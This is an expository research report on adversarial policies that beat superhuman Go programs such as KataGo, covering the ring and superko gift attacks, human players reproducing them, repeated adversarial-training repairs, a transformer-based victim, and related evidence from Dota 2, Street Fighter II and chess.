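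To rule out these explanations, the team chose ten positions from games that an earlier version of the adversary had won. Each was KataGo's last chance to win with correct play. With 1,600 visits, KataGo had made a losing move in all ten. It preferred a winning move in five with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. More search therefore helps KataGo judge these positions, although ten hand-picked examples can't show how much it helps in general.

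The fully trained adversary created positions that were harder for KataGo to solve. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games it won against KataGo playing with a million visits. They then gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move, about 100 times more search than programs typically use in tournaments against each other. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five positions.

Until the search reaches the capture, the value network rates the ring as safe, so only the policy network's probabilities can guide the search. If the policy network also treats the ring as safe, it may give the adversary's attacking moves very low probabilities.

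For example, suppose the policy network gives each attacking move a probability of 2%, and the search always considers the right replies for KataGo. A sequence of three attacking moves would get about one visit in 125,000, and a sequence of four about one in six million. Each extra attacking move therefore makes the capture 50 times harder to find. Once the search finds the capture, the bad result will lead it to visit that sequence more often, but by then KataGo may already have had to choose its move.

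The real adversary seems to have learned to delay the capture. The team sampled 25 wins by the earlier version against KataGo with relatively little search, and 25 by the fully trained version against KataGo with ten million visits. The average number of moves by both sides between KataGo's last chance and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). The positions from the fully trained version's games also looked more complicated to the expert.

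With unlimited search, KataGo would examine every continuation to the end of the game and never make a mistake. However much KataGo searches in practice, though, an adversary can set deeper traps without searching more deeply itself. The adversary's win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits peaked when the adversary used between 128 and 600 visits. Its network had apparently learned the strategy well enough during training that more search did not help.

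### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

The same adversary beat two other superhuman Go programs, though much less often. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits a move, and ELF used 80,000. At these settings, each program won most of its games against KataGo with 128 visits, which is also superhuman.

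A novice would have practically no chance of winning even one of more than 100 games against Leela Zero or ELF, so a few wins are probably not luck. In the discussion of the results, Wang used the Elo system to estimate how strong an ordinary player would need to be to win that often. The world's top-ranked human was rated 3,828 at the time. A player who won 3.5% of games against that person would be rated about 3,245, good enough for the world's top 250. Leela Zero and ELF are stronger than the top human, so winning 3.5% of games against them should require even more skill.

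This conclusion holds despite the small samples. Five wins in 142 games are consistent with a true win rate as low as about 1%, but even a 1% win rate against the top human would imply a rating of around 3,000, which is still professional strength. The adversary loses to novices, so general skill can't explain these results. It also won its games by capturing rings, as it did against KataGo.

The adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF probably reflect how closely it had adapted to KataGo. Wang and colleagues point out that its search still predicted KataGo's moves, so it repeatedly got the other programs' moves wrong. The two programs may also tend to play moves that make a ring harder to set up.

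Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo on positions with large rings. He reports in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that all three misjudged these positions as badly as KataGo did. He expects that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF would win consistently. People can adapt to a new opponent without retraining a network, and Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the ring attack after studying the adversary's games.

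## Weaknesses found or used by human players

A strong human player can carry out the ring attack without a computer's help. Yet KataGo had been public for more than three years before Wang and colleagues described the attack, and they know of nobody who had used it in that time. Professionals and amateurs had, however, found several other weaknesses in neural Go programs by playing and analysing games.

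The ring weakness was hard to find by accident. Based on Wu's estimate of how often large rings of doubtful safety occur, someone who played two games a day for three years would see at most about two. They would also have to realise that KataGo had misjudged the position. Many people use KataGo to check their own judgement, but its evaluations give almost no warning of the danger. A student who tried the adversary's early moves would see them marked as mistakes and probably stop playing them.

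### Weaknesses that players already knew

Wang and colleagues list the known failures of Go programs, drawing largely on discussions with Wu. One involves ladders, often the first tactic a beginner learns. In a ladder, a player adds a stone to a chain in atari (one move from capture), and the opponent has only one move that puts it back in atari. The same shape then repeats one point further along the diagonal, sometimes for dozens of moves. The opponent captures the chain if it reaches the edge or enemy stones. If it reaches friendly stones first, it escapes, usually leaving the opponent's position badly damaged.

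The outcome of a ladder can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board. People can check for it by following the diagonal, but many neural programs misjudge ladders, even with thousands of playouts a move. Wu solved this in KataGo with hand-written code that works out ladders and passes the answer to the network.

Programs also sometimes failed to detect that an opponent could capture a very large group within a move or two, which an intermediate player would have noticed. Wu reduced this problem in KataGo by giving its network liberty counts as an input. Another weakness was in the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated corner opening, and he dealt with it by adding many of the opening's variations to the training. Other programs still play some of these variations badly. All these repairs depended on somebody noticing the mistake.

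Mirror Go is an old trick in which a player copies the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. It rarely comes up in a program's training, but a long game gives the program many chances to play a good move that also breaks the symmetry. Wang and colleagues wrote a simple program that mirrors its opponent, but it had little success against the strongest KataGo network once KataGo used at least 4 visits a move.

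Michael Dennis, a member of Wang and colleagues' team, built a position by hand that is easy for people and hard for KataGo. Black has several separate groups and wins by connecting them all, then capturing a large white group. Whenever White plays in a gap between two black groups, Black only has to connect them immediately. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. The team suspects that KataGo struggles because one mistake in a long sequence loses the game. The position inspired their project, but it wouldn't arise in a real game, so it didn't give anyone a way to beat KataGo from the start of a game.

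The list also includes KataGo's misjudgement of large rings, but nobody knew that an opponent could cause it consistently. Wang and colleagues consider the ring weakness unusual because it affects the best programs even when they search a lot, reliably decides the game, and doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. The other known weaknesses have only some of these features. Mistakes with ladders can decide games, for example, but KataGo no longer has that problem.

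### Lee Sedol's win against AlphaGo

The most famous human win over a Go program came in Seoul in March 2016, when Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles, beat DeepMind's AlphaGo in the fourth of their five games. He lost the other four. AlphaGo had learned first from 30 million positions in games between strong players and then from millions of games against itself, according to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*.

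Lee changed the course of the fourth game with move 78, a wedge in the centre. AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human would play it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo then made a series of poor moves and resigned. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. The value network gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and its estimate fell sharply only around move 87. KataGo's estimates fall similarly late when it loses a ring of stones.

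The one-in-10,000 figure doesn't by itself show a weakness, because AlphaGo assigned the same probability to its own celebrated move 37 in the second game, which SMARTmania describes as the move that surprised the human. A search guided by these probabilities may neglect an unlikely move, but it can also find that the move is good.

Lee's win shows that a brilliant move could push AlphaGo into a position it misjudged. It doesn't show that he had a method for repeating this, and he lost the fifth game. AlphaGo was also much closer to human strength than later programs. A newer version won 60 online games in a row under the name Master, and AlphaGo then beat Ke Jie, a leading Chinese professional, 3–0 in 2017, as 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) recounts. Those 63 games gave strong players a chance to find a weakness, but each player had only a few attempts.

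### OpenAI Five's public games

In April 2019, three years after Lee's match, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five for a few days, giving human players many more attempts than Lee had. The program had learned the five-a-side video game Dota 2 mainly by self-play and had just beaten the reigning world champions. OpenAI's paper *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that it won 7,215 of 7,257 games against the public, or 99.4%.

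This record includes 3,140 games that human teams abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Excluding those games, the program won 99.0%. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams, so 13 of those losses were to teams that had already beaten it.

Repeated wins suggest that some teams won by more than luck. They might have found a flaw, or they might simply have been very good at Dota 2. Distinguishing these explanations would require the test that Wang and colleagues used in Go, which is to see whether the winning teams lose to ordinary opponents that the program beats. The win counts do show that an overall win rate of 99.4% is compatible with a few opponents winning regularly.

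### Kellin Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's game records. He then used it without any computer assistance during play. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, and the paper give these results:

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | Even games | Won 14 of 15 |
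| JBXKata005 | Given 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones | Won in all cases |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits a move | Won |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits a move | Won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits a move | Won 6 of 9 |

JBXKata005 was a customised version of KataGo that someone outside the team ran on the KGS Go server. It was the strongest program available there at the time. Pelrine also captured a ring in the one even game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

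In the nine-stone game, the program's extra stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start, making it slightly harder to set up. By move 141 he had encircled the program's ring but left many gaps. The program could easily have made the ring safe or captured important stones, but by move 227 it had lost the ring and resigned.

Against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had created a position in which KataGo's best move was to fill the last gap in the ring. KataGo's error was therefore failing to protect the ring afterwards, not completing it. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. Throughout the game he had to hold enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the result.

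Pelrine had to take a bigger risk in the game against Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. At move 95, he passed up a safe connecting move to try to encircle the ring. Leela Zero could still have survived by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it did not detect the threat in time.

Pelrine's wins show that a person can exploit the weakness with a plan simple enough to remember and robust enough to survive a player's inaccuracies. The adversary's win rate could not show this, because a computer opponent might have relied on precise sequences that work only against one network, or on calculations that no person could follow. Pelrine could also adjust to a new opponent. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero, which the trained adversary rarely beat, although Leela Zero searched less in his games.

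Pelrine needed much less access than the adversary had during its training. He didn't need the programs' weights, the output of their networks or many practice games against each one. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop an exploit against a public program and then use it against a private one.

Other players, working independently of the team, soon used the ring attack by hand against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. FineArt belongs to the Chinese company Tencent, which has not released it for others to copy and attack. Wang and colleagues give no win rates for these games, so the list shows how widely the attack can work but not how reliably.

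### Shin Jin-seo's match with a head start

In July 2026, the top-ranked human Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. He placed two extra stones on the board before each game, an advantage that The Korea Times puts at 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, enough to examine 26,000 variations, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Shin had five hours a game, and KataGo wasn't allowed to calculate while he was thinking.

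Shin lost the first game after KataGo chose a very unusual opening. According to 羊城晚报, he told reporters that two moves had wiped out everything he had prepared. He avoided fighting at first, but a small mistake at move 90 forced him to attack a white group in the centre. The group escaped, and he eventually resigned.

In the second game, Shin followed a standard sequence of more than 50 moves without an error, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. He then cut a large white group in two with move 102 and won by 4.5 points. In the third game, he concentrated on territory and won by 11.5 points, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

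If he really started 18.5 points ahead, KataGo gained about 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third. It outplayed him even in the games it lost, but not by enough to overcome the handicap. In the ring games, by contrast, KataGo builds a huge lead and then squanders it.

In an interview for Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), Shin said that he had planned around KataGo always playing the move it rated best. He thought this had worked in the third game but was less sure about the second. He also told reporters that KataGo takes no desperate risks when it is behind. A human giving a handicap might set traps for the weaker player, whereas KataGo's search models its opponent as replying as well as KataGo would.

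This habit may make KataGo worse at giving handicaps, but Shin's wins don't show that it is exploitable. With two extra stones, Black starts with an 18.5-point lead, which is very likely enough to force a win, though nobody has proved it. If it is enough, Black would win all three games with perfect play by both sides, and Shin, playing Black, won two.

The result was still impressive. Shin had never won with two stones in practice, even against weaker versions of KataGo with less computing time. Some analysts had suggested before the match he might need six. He said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo regularly with two.

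He also told Seoul Shinmun that humans could never beat such a program on even terms, even if all of humanity made it a goal. That is reasonable for ordinary play, but Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin in normal games, had already beaten a version of KataGo after giving it nine stones. Their results differed because Pelrine knew about a specific flaw, though the programs they faced were several years apart and may not have had the flaw to the same degree.

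### Ke Jie's claim

Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that people could now beat the strongest Go programs by pretending to be idiots, according to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a post by the Chinese media account 三言财经. In the method he described, the player makes messy moves that draw the program into following along, and gradually wears it down. Ke said this could work even after giving the program nine stones, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it.

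The post doesn't cite any game in which Ke did this himself, so it is weak evidence of a new exploit. He said the idea came from researchers who had set very weak programs against strong ones and then found that humans could copy the weak programs. This sounds like the work of Wang and colleagues, and the nine-stone claim matches Pelrine's game, so Ke was probably describing the ring attack or something close to it.

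If so, his description leaves out what makes the attack difficult. Wang and colleagues tested simple programs that played random moves or stuck to the edge of the board, and none did well against the patched KataGo, even when KataGo used no search. Many moves in the ring attack look senseless, but together they have to build a particular structure and leave the attacker enough points elsewhere to win.

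Nobody can check whether the attack would have worked against AlphaGo in 2017, because DeepMind never released the program. Other programs of similar design misjudge large rings of stones, so AlphaGo may well have too. Even if it did, Ke Jie would have needed to find the attack without a trained adversary to learn from.

Discovering an exploit is much harder than copying it. The adversary needed long training to discover the ring strategy, and most of its moves along the way looked terrible. A person experimenting in the same way would lose game after game with little sign of progress. Human players are good at finding mistakes that come up in normal games, and they can show that an exploit is simple and robust by using it themselves. If they find nothing, the program may still have a weakness that appears only after a long series of moves no sensible player would try.

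## Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022, soon after the ring attack became public, David Wu began training KataGo on more positions with large rings of stones, which it had been misjudging. Researchers call this adversarial training, meaning further training on positions or games in which an opponent exploited the program. Over the next year and a half, it almost completely stopped each attack that Wu trained KataGo against. But every new adversary that researchers trained against the repaired program won a large share of its games.

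### KataGo's first repair

Wu wrote a set of positions based on the adversary's strategy, and KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from them, according to Tseng and colleagues. Whenever a side lost a ring that the value network had rated as safe, training adjusted the network's prediction. Go players online kept finding other arrangements of the ring, and as Wu added these, the share of games started from the set rose to a few tenths of a percent.

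The amount of training data added was small, but large rings are rare enough for it to matter. If Wu is right that rings of doubtful safety occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games, the first set of positions increased the number of such games by at least 80%.

The repair worked against the original adversary, which had won every test game against the unrepaired KataGo when KataGo played without search. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that a KataGo network from May 2023, also playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games against this adversary. By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost to it.

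Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, this time against the May 2023 network. After 168 million more training steps, it won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move. It also won 7 of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000 visits, though with so few games the true win rate could plausibly be from 7% to 33%. The adversary still captured rings, but it now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. KataGo had learned to handle some rings from five months of examples, but much of that skill did not carry over to others.

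### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, which had received a year of adversarial training. To encourage a different kind of attack, they started one adversary from an early copy of the original adversary, saved before it began to rely on rings. The new adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo with 512 visits, well above the 64 that KataGo needs to be superhuman. Training it took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

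This adversary wins by getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The trick depends on superko, the rule against recreating an earlier board position. The position has three points in a row, with a KataGo stone on the middle one and the other two empty. The adversary's stones surround the left and middle points, and KataGo's stones surround the right one.

KataGo adds a stone on the left point, which leaves its two stones with a single liberty, on the right. The adversary plays there and captures both. The capturing stone now has only one liberty, the middle point, so KataGo would normally capture it by playing there. But this would restore the board to its position before KataGo added its second stone, so superko forbids it.

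KataGo can recapture once the board has changed elsewhere, for example after it makes a threat that the adversary must answer. If KataGo has no such threat, the adversary fills the middle point on its next turn and keeps the left point as an eye. In the games the adversary wins, this extra eye saves a large group that should have been dead.

The matches used positional superko, which compares only the stones on the board. Situational superko, which also considers whose turn it is, would allow the recapture because the same board would come up with the other player to move. Even then, KataGo would gain nothing from the gift, since the recapture would only return the board to its earlier state.

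KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network has an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. The network may have failed to learn this exception because superko almost never affects who is winning, and because similar shapes are harmless in ordinary games when the moves come in a different order.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a typical game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times. After move 263, the adversary had one eye at the top of the board, so another offer there would give it a second. KataGo made that offer at move 344. It still appeared to be ahead, but at move 366 it made the same mistake on the left side and lost.

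Extra search protects KataGo from this attack much better than from the ring attack. The loss always comes a few moves after the gift, whereas a ring adversary can delay the capture. The gift adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo with a single visit, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. He could set up the right shapes, but KataGo didn't offer the stones.

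The weakness behind the gift attack seems to predate the ring repair. After Tseng and colleagues told Wu about the attack, he found that older networks also misjudged the positions it produced. The gift adversary couldn't beat the original 2022 network, probably because it had specialised in steering the newer network into those positions. The attack shows that large rings weren't KataGo's only exploitable weakness, although they were the only one that Wang and colleagues had found to work against deep search.

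### A second repair and a larger ring

Ring attacks also continued to work. Tseng and colleagues further trained the adversary that had won 47% of its games, regularly replacing its victim with KataGo's latest network. Against the December 2023 network, it won 91% of games at 512 visits, 65% at 4,096 and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect the repair reduced the number of ring positions KataGo misjudged, so only a narrower attack would work reliably.

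In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. The ring adversary's win rate fell faster than the original adversary's had after the first repair, which took several hundred million training steps to have a large effect.

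Tseng and colleagues then trained the 47% adversary further, against the May 2024 network. It won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It made a bigger, more elongated ring and left the surrounding stones with plenty of liberties, so KataGo probably had to look further ahead to detect the danger.

This extra training took the equivalent of 293 days on a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor, less than 1% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues stopped while the adversary was still improving, because training against a victim that searches more takes a lot of compute.

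The large-ring adversary also beat the older December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against that network. The earlier search used 1,098 GPU-days, nearly four times as many as the later one, but missed the better attack. Tseng and colleagues guess that it settled by chance on a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve. Judging a program by the best attack from one search can therefore overstate its safety.

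Pelrine had a similar experience when he copied the two attacks by hand. With the narrower ring, he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits, and to win he had to distract KataGo at the critical moment by threatening a valuable capture elsewhere. With the larger ring, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

These results show that a modest number of ring positions is not enough to teach KataGo to handle rings in general. One reason may be the variety of possible ring fights. A ring can be large or small, it can have an eye or none, and the groups inside and outside it can have any number of liberties. Just five such features with four possibilities each would give 1,024 combinations. Rings made up well under 1% of KataGo's training games, so it might still learn the general rule from many more examples.

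### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues tried much more adversarial training, alternating between training a victim and training an adversary. They hoped that repeated rounds would eventually leave no attacks that worked. The first victim was the unrepaired 2022 network, and the first adversary was the one that had beaten it.

In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Preliminary experiments had shown that too many games against the adversary weakened the victim's ordinary play, while too few slowed the repair of its weakness. When the victim stopped improving against the adversary, Tseng and colleagues froze the victim and trained the adversary to beat it.

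At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, and it also beat earlier adversaries. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though amateurs could beat the adversary. With only 4 visits, the victims remained vulnerable throughout.

Each new adversary found another kind of ring. One put a very large group inside the ring, and another used a small diamond of stones. Two built inner groups around kos, shapes in which the players can take turns capturing single stones. A person who knows how to stop one ring attack almost certainly knows how to stop them all, but the victims apparently had to learn each variation separately.

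The ninth adversary provides the best test of the final victim, because the victim never trained against it. The adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it and its eight predecessors took 26% as much computation as training the final victim. The adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which hadn't been part of its training.

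An outside attacker wouldn't have had all the earlier victims to practise on, so Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against only the final victim, again starting from the early copy that didn't rely on rings. Trained with 5% as much computation as the victim, this adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, and it had stopped improving.

This adversary leaves many of its stones in atari, according to *Iterated adversarial training*. It also gets the victim to form bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a two-point gap between them. A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one point of the gap, the player can join the pairs at the other. The adversary waits until the joints are part of a surrounded ring, then threatens to split one. The victim connects it, and the adversary captures the whole ring on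 the next move. The victim should instead have captured one of the adversary's stones in atari.

Tseng and colleagues trained one more adversary, starting from the fully trained original. It passes on its first few turns, then builds a ring. It won 91% of games against the final victim at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096.

The ninth adversary beat the final victim in 59% of games at 4,096 visits, but the victim would have looked almost safe at that setting if Tseng and colleagues had trained only the last two adversaries. They warn that even a long plateau in training is hard to interpret, because the original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that beat deep search.

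The nine rounds show that a handful of repairs would not exhaust the ring attacks, but the effect of hundreds of rounds is unknown. Several of the later adversaries were also rather weak because training them had come to require too much compute, so their victims had less to learn from.

The defence also made the victim somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network beat the final victim in 66% of games, although both were far stronger than any human. KataGo's own repair used much less adversarial training, and its networks kept getting stronger.

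### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu had suggested that the ring weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues tested this by building a Go program around a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches (2 by 2 points in their program). Every patch can receive information from all the others in a single layer, so the network doesn't have to count liberties by passing totals from stone to stone.

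The transformer learned entirely from games against itself, so it couldn't have copied the mistakes of a convolutional network. It was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits and superhuman at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits, even though splitting the search across 64 threads weakened it slightly.

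Without extra training, the original ring adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand with a ring and found this easier than attacking the repaired KataGo networks.

To check that rings caused the mistakes, Tseng and colleagues constructed a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone so that the ring no longer closed, that estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the original position correctly.

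These results show that the weakness does not require convolution. Wu's explanation could still describe how KataGo makes the mistake, but the transformer, which lacks that restriction, learned to make a similar one. A much deeper transformer might do better, but lack of depth is a less likely explanation because the transformer also made errors on small boards, where information has less distance to travel.

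More self-play didn't help either. The transformer became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training and showed no sign of becoming less vulnerable as its play improved. A small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained for comparison followed the same pattern.

Self-play is now a more likely cause, though the problem could also lie in deep learning more generally. The transformer's one loss to a professional is consistent with the first explanation. In that game, Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger, the corner opening whose variations Wu had to add to KataGo's training. The transformer hadn't trained on those variations, and self-play had apparently left it with the same gap as KataGo, though the two networks are very different.

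### What the repairs achieved

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched deeply. This table gives the results for the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained. The computation listed for each adversary includes the computation for any earlier adversary it started from.

| Defended program | Adversary | Training computation, compared with the victim's | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
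|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Narrow ring | 13% | 91% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Final victim of nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Final victim of nine rounds | Bamboo joints | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Final victim of nine rounds | Early passes | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
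| Transformer | Ring | 467% | – | – | 78% |

*A dash marks a combination for which the comparison gives no exact figure.*

By contrast, the original adversary won 97% of its games against the unrepaired KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million. The defended programs did far better with far fewer visits, but part of the difference may come from how the adversaries trained. The original adversary had practised against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits. In the extra training for the new attacks on KataGo and on the final victim, the victim used at most 1,024. The new adversaries might have become better at beating deep search if their victims had used more visits in training.

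Defenders can also point out that any known attack takes relatively little compute to stop. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think they could have saved 420 GPU-days in the fourth round by starting the adversary against the final version of the victim with very little search. Even without such waste, finding each new attack would have taken much more compute than defending against it.

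This difference in effort helps the defender only after they have found or suffered the attack and can train against it. Until the defender notices a new attack, whoever found it can keep using it. Because each repair takes little effort, one possible solution is to collect a large enough set of attacks and train against them all. Tseng and colleagues think this might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

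*Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' own summary of the project, says that new attacks required more training computation than attacks on an undefended KataGo. This is true of the total for the ring adversaries that beat KataGo's later networks. The large-ring adversary took 3,671 GPU-days, compared with 2,223 for the original adversary. But most of that training had already been done, and anyone who started with the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network would have needed only the last 293 GPU-days.

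The transformer was the only victim trained with less compute than its adversary, which used nearly five times as much in total. This is weak evidence of how robust the transformer is, because Tseng and colleagues had trained it for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 40,000 for the May 2024 KataGo network.

### Cheaper attacks and more varied opponents

If generating attacks takes most of the compute in adversarial training, a method that needs less compute would help most. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, the method that found tactical errors in simulated football, as a faster alternative to training adversaries. In Go, such a method could supply more diverse training positions, though many of them might never arise against a real opponent. Tseng and colleagues also suggest latent adversarial training, which alters the numbers inside a network instead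 of searching for actual positions that cause mistakes.

Another approach is to train the program against a varied population of opponents from the start. One method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a pool of policies and measures how well each does against the others. It then calculates an equilibrium mixture of the pool, trains a new policy to beat that mixture, and adds the new policy to the pool. In principle, one of these new policies could learn the ring attack. In Go, however, training each one might take as much computation as training one of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries.

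The experiments in *Reinforcement Learning*, in which a trained exploiter beat policies from every method, suggest that a population is no guarantee. They used the fighting game Street Fighter II, with both players controlling the same character. Against each method's highest-rated policy on each side of the screen, the exploiter's average win rates were:

| Training method | Left-hand player | Right-hand player |
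|---|---:|---:|
| Built-in computer opponent only | 99% | 99% |
| Two policies learning against each other | 96% | 91% |
| The same, with one learning more slowly | 96% | 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 100% | 95% |
| PSRO | 97% | 88% |
| League training | 94% | 94% |

Fictitious self-play, PSRO and league training all use populations of policies. League training, which DeepMind developed for StarCraft II, includes opponents trained only to exploit the main policies. It produced much better policies for ordinary play here. Its best left-hand policy was rated 1,682, compared with 1,082 for the best one from two policies learning against each other, but the exploiter beat both almost equally often. Human players could also beat the trained policies fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and well-timed low kicks.

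These policies were far from superhuman, and the game's built-in opponent could beat most of them. The test also used one policy from each population, whereas the theory behind fictitious play and PSRO concerns a mixture of policies, which could be harder to exploit than any of its members. The results therefore don't show that population training would fail in Go, but they give little reason to assume that it would work.

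### Seeking an equilibrium or adapting during play

Other methods try to reach a policy that no opponent can exploit, instead of repairing one weakness at a time. The regret-based method behind Cepheus achieved this almost perfectly in limit poker, but it had to cover the entire game. DeepNash, a DeepMind program for the board game Stratego, uses a learning rule meant to settle at an equilibrium instead of cycling around it. Tseng and colleagues consider this approach promising because it has worked in Stratego, whose game tree is $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's.

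Success in a game as large as Stratego shows that the method can produce a strong player, but not how exploitable that player is. Nobody can calculate a best response in the full game either. The natural test would be to train a Go program this way and then attack it with victim-play, which has beaten every defence so far.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting a program change while it is under attack. The adversaries all trained against frozen victims, which kept making the same kinds of mistake however often they lost. A program that learned from each loss could remove a weakness before the adversary learned to exploit it reliably. The nine rounds show that a victim can quickly learn to stop a particular ring attack, at least when it has plenty of games to learn from.

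This defence would work best if attackers could practise only against the live program. If they could copy it, they could switch off its learning, develop the attack in private, and might then win important games before the program adapted. Keeping the program secret would give only partial protection, because attacks also carry over between programs, as the ninth adversary's wins against the December 2023 network show.

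### KataGo since May 2024

The published tests of the ring attack end with the May 2024 network. That month, KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger design. Tseng and colleagues didn't test these because they would have had to adapt their attack software to a new version of KataGo. No known report measures how well KataGo's networks from 2025 or 2026 handle rings, or how a newly trained adversary does against them.

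KataGo's newer networks may well resist all the published attacks, especially if Wu has continued to add positions from those attacks to its training. But they may still be vulnerable to new ones. Researchers trained new adversaries against the repaired networks of May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024, and found a successful ring attack each time. Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in July 2026 doesn't show whether the newer networks can still be exploited, since he won with a head start and careful territorial play.

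## The evidence from chess

As of October 2026, no known publication describes an adversary that beats a full-strength chess engine from the normal starting position. Leela Chess Zero is the obvious engine to attack because anyone can download it and it shares its AlphaZero design with KataGo. Its main rival, Stockfish, searches many more positions and evaluates them with a much smaller neural network. Both engines badly misjudge some positions, including a few that amateurs understand, but nobody has shown how to steer either engine into such a position and win.

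### An early attack on a chess program

The closest published attempt is in the first version of the 2020 paper by Timbers and colleagues. They trained their own AlphaZero-style chess program, then trained an adversary to attack copies saved at different stages of the program's training. The adversary learned to exploit the copy from 50,000 training steps but failed against copies from 100,000 steps or later.

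Even the later copies were weak by engine standards. With search, the program could beat Stockfish at level 5, but no higher, on a strength scale of 0 to 20. Without search, it couldn't beat level 0.

The same method exploited a much stronger Go program, no matter how much that program searched. Comparing the two games is unfair, though, because the Go adversary won through the automatic counting of dead stones, and chess has no similar rule. The chess adversary also started from random weights, and Timbers and colleagues attribute its failure to never finding a first win to learn from. They suggested first training it to predict the results of games the victim played against itself. A curriculum of weaker opponents later helped their adversary in Go and might have helped in chess too.

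The attempt is therefore weak evidence about whether Leela can be exploited. It used 68 of Google's AI chips for about a day, whereas Wang and colleagues trained their main adversary with 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

An attack on Leela's network without search would be easier, but it would prove less than the same kind of attack did in Go. KataGo's network alone plays at roughly professional level. A bot that uses only Leela's policy network is rated above 2600 in fast games on the website Lichess, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), which places it clearly below the best humans. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) puts AlphaZero's chess network about 1,000 Elo points below the full program, which by the Elo formula means the full program would score about 316 points for every point the network scored.

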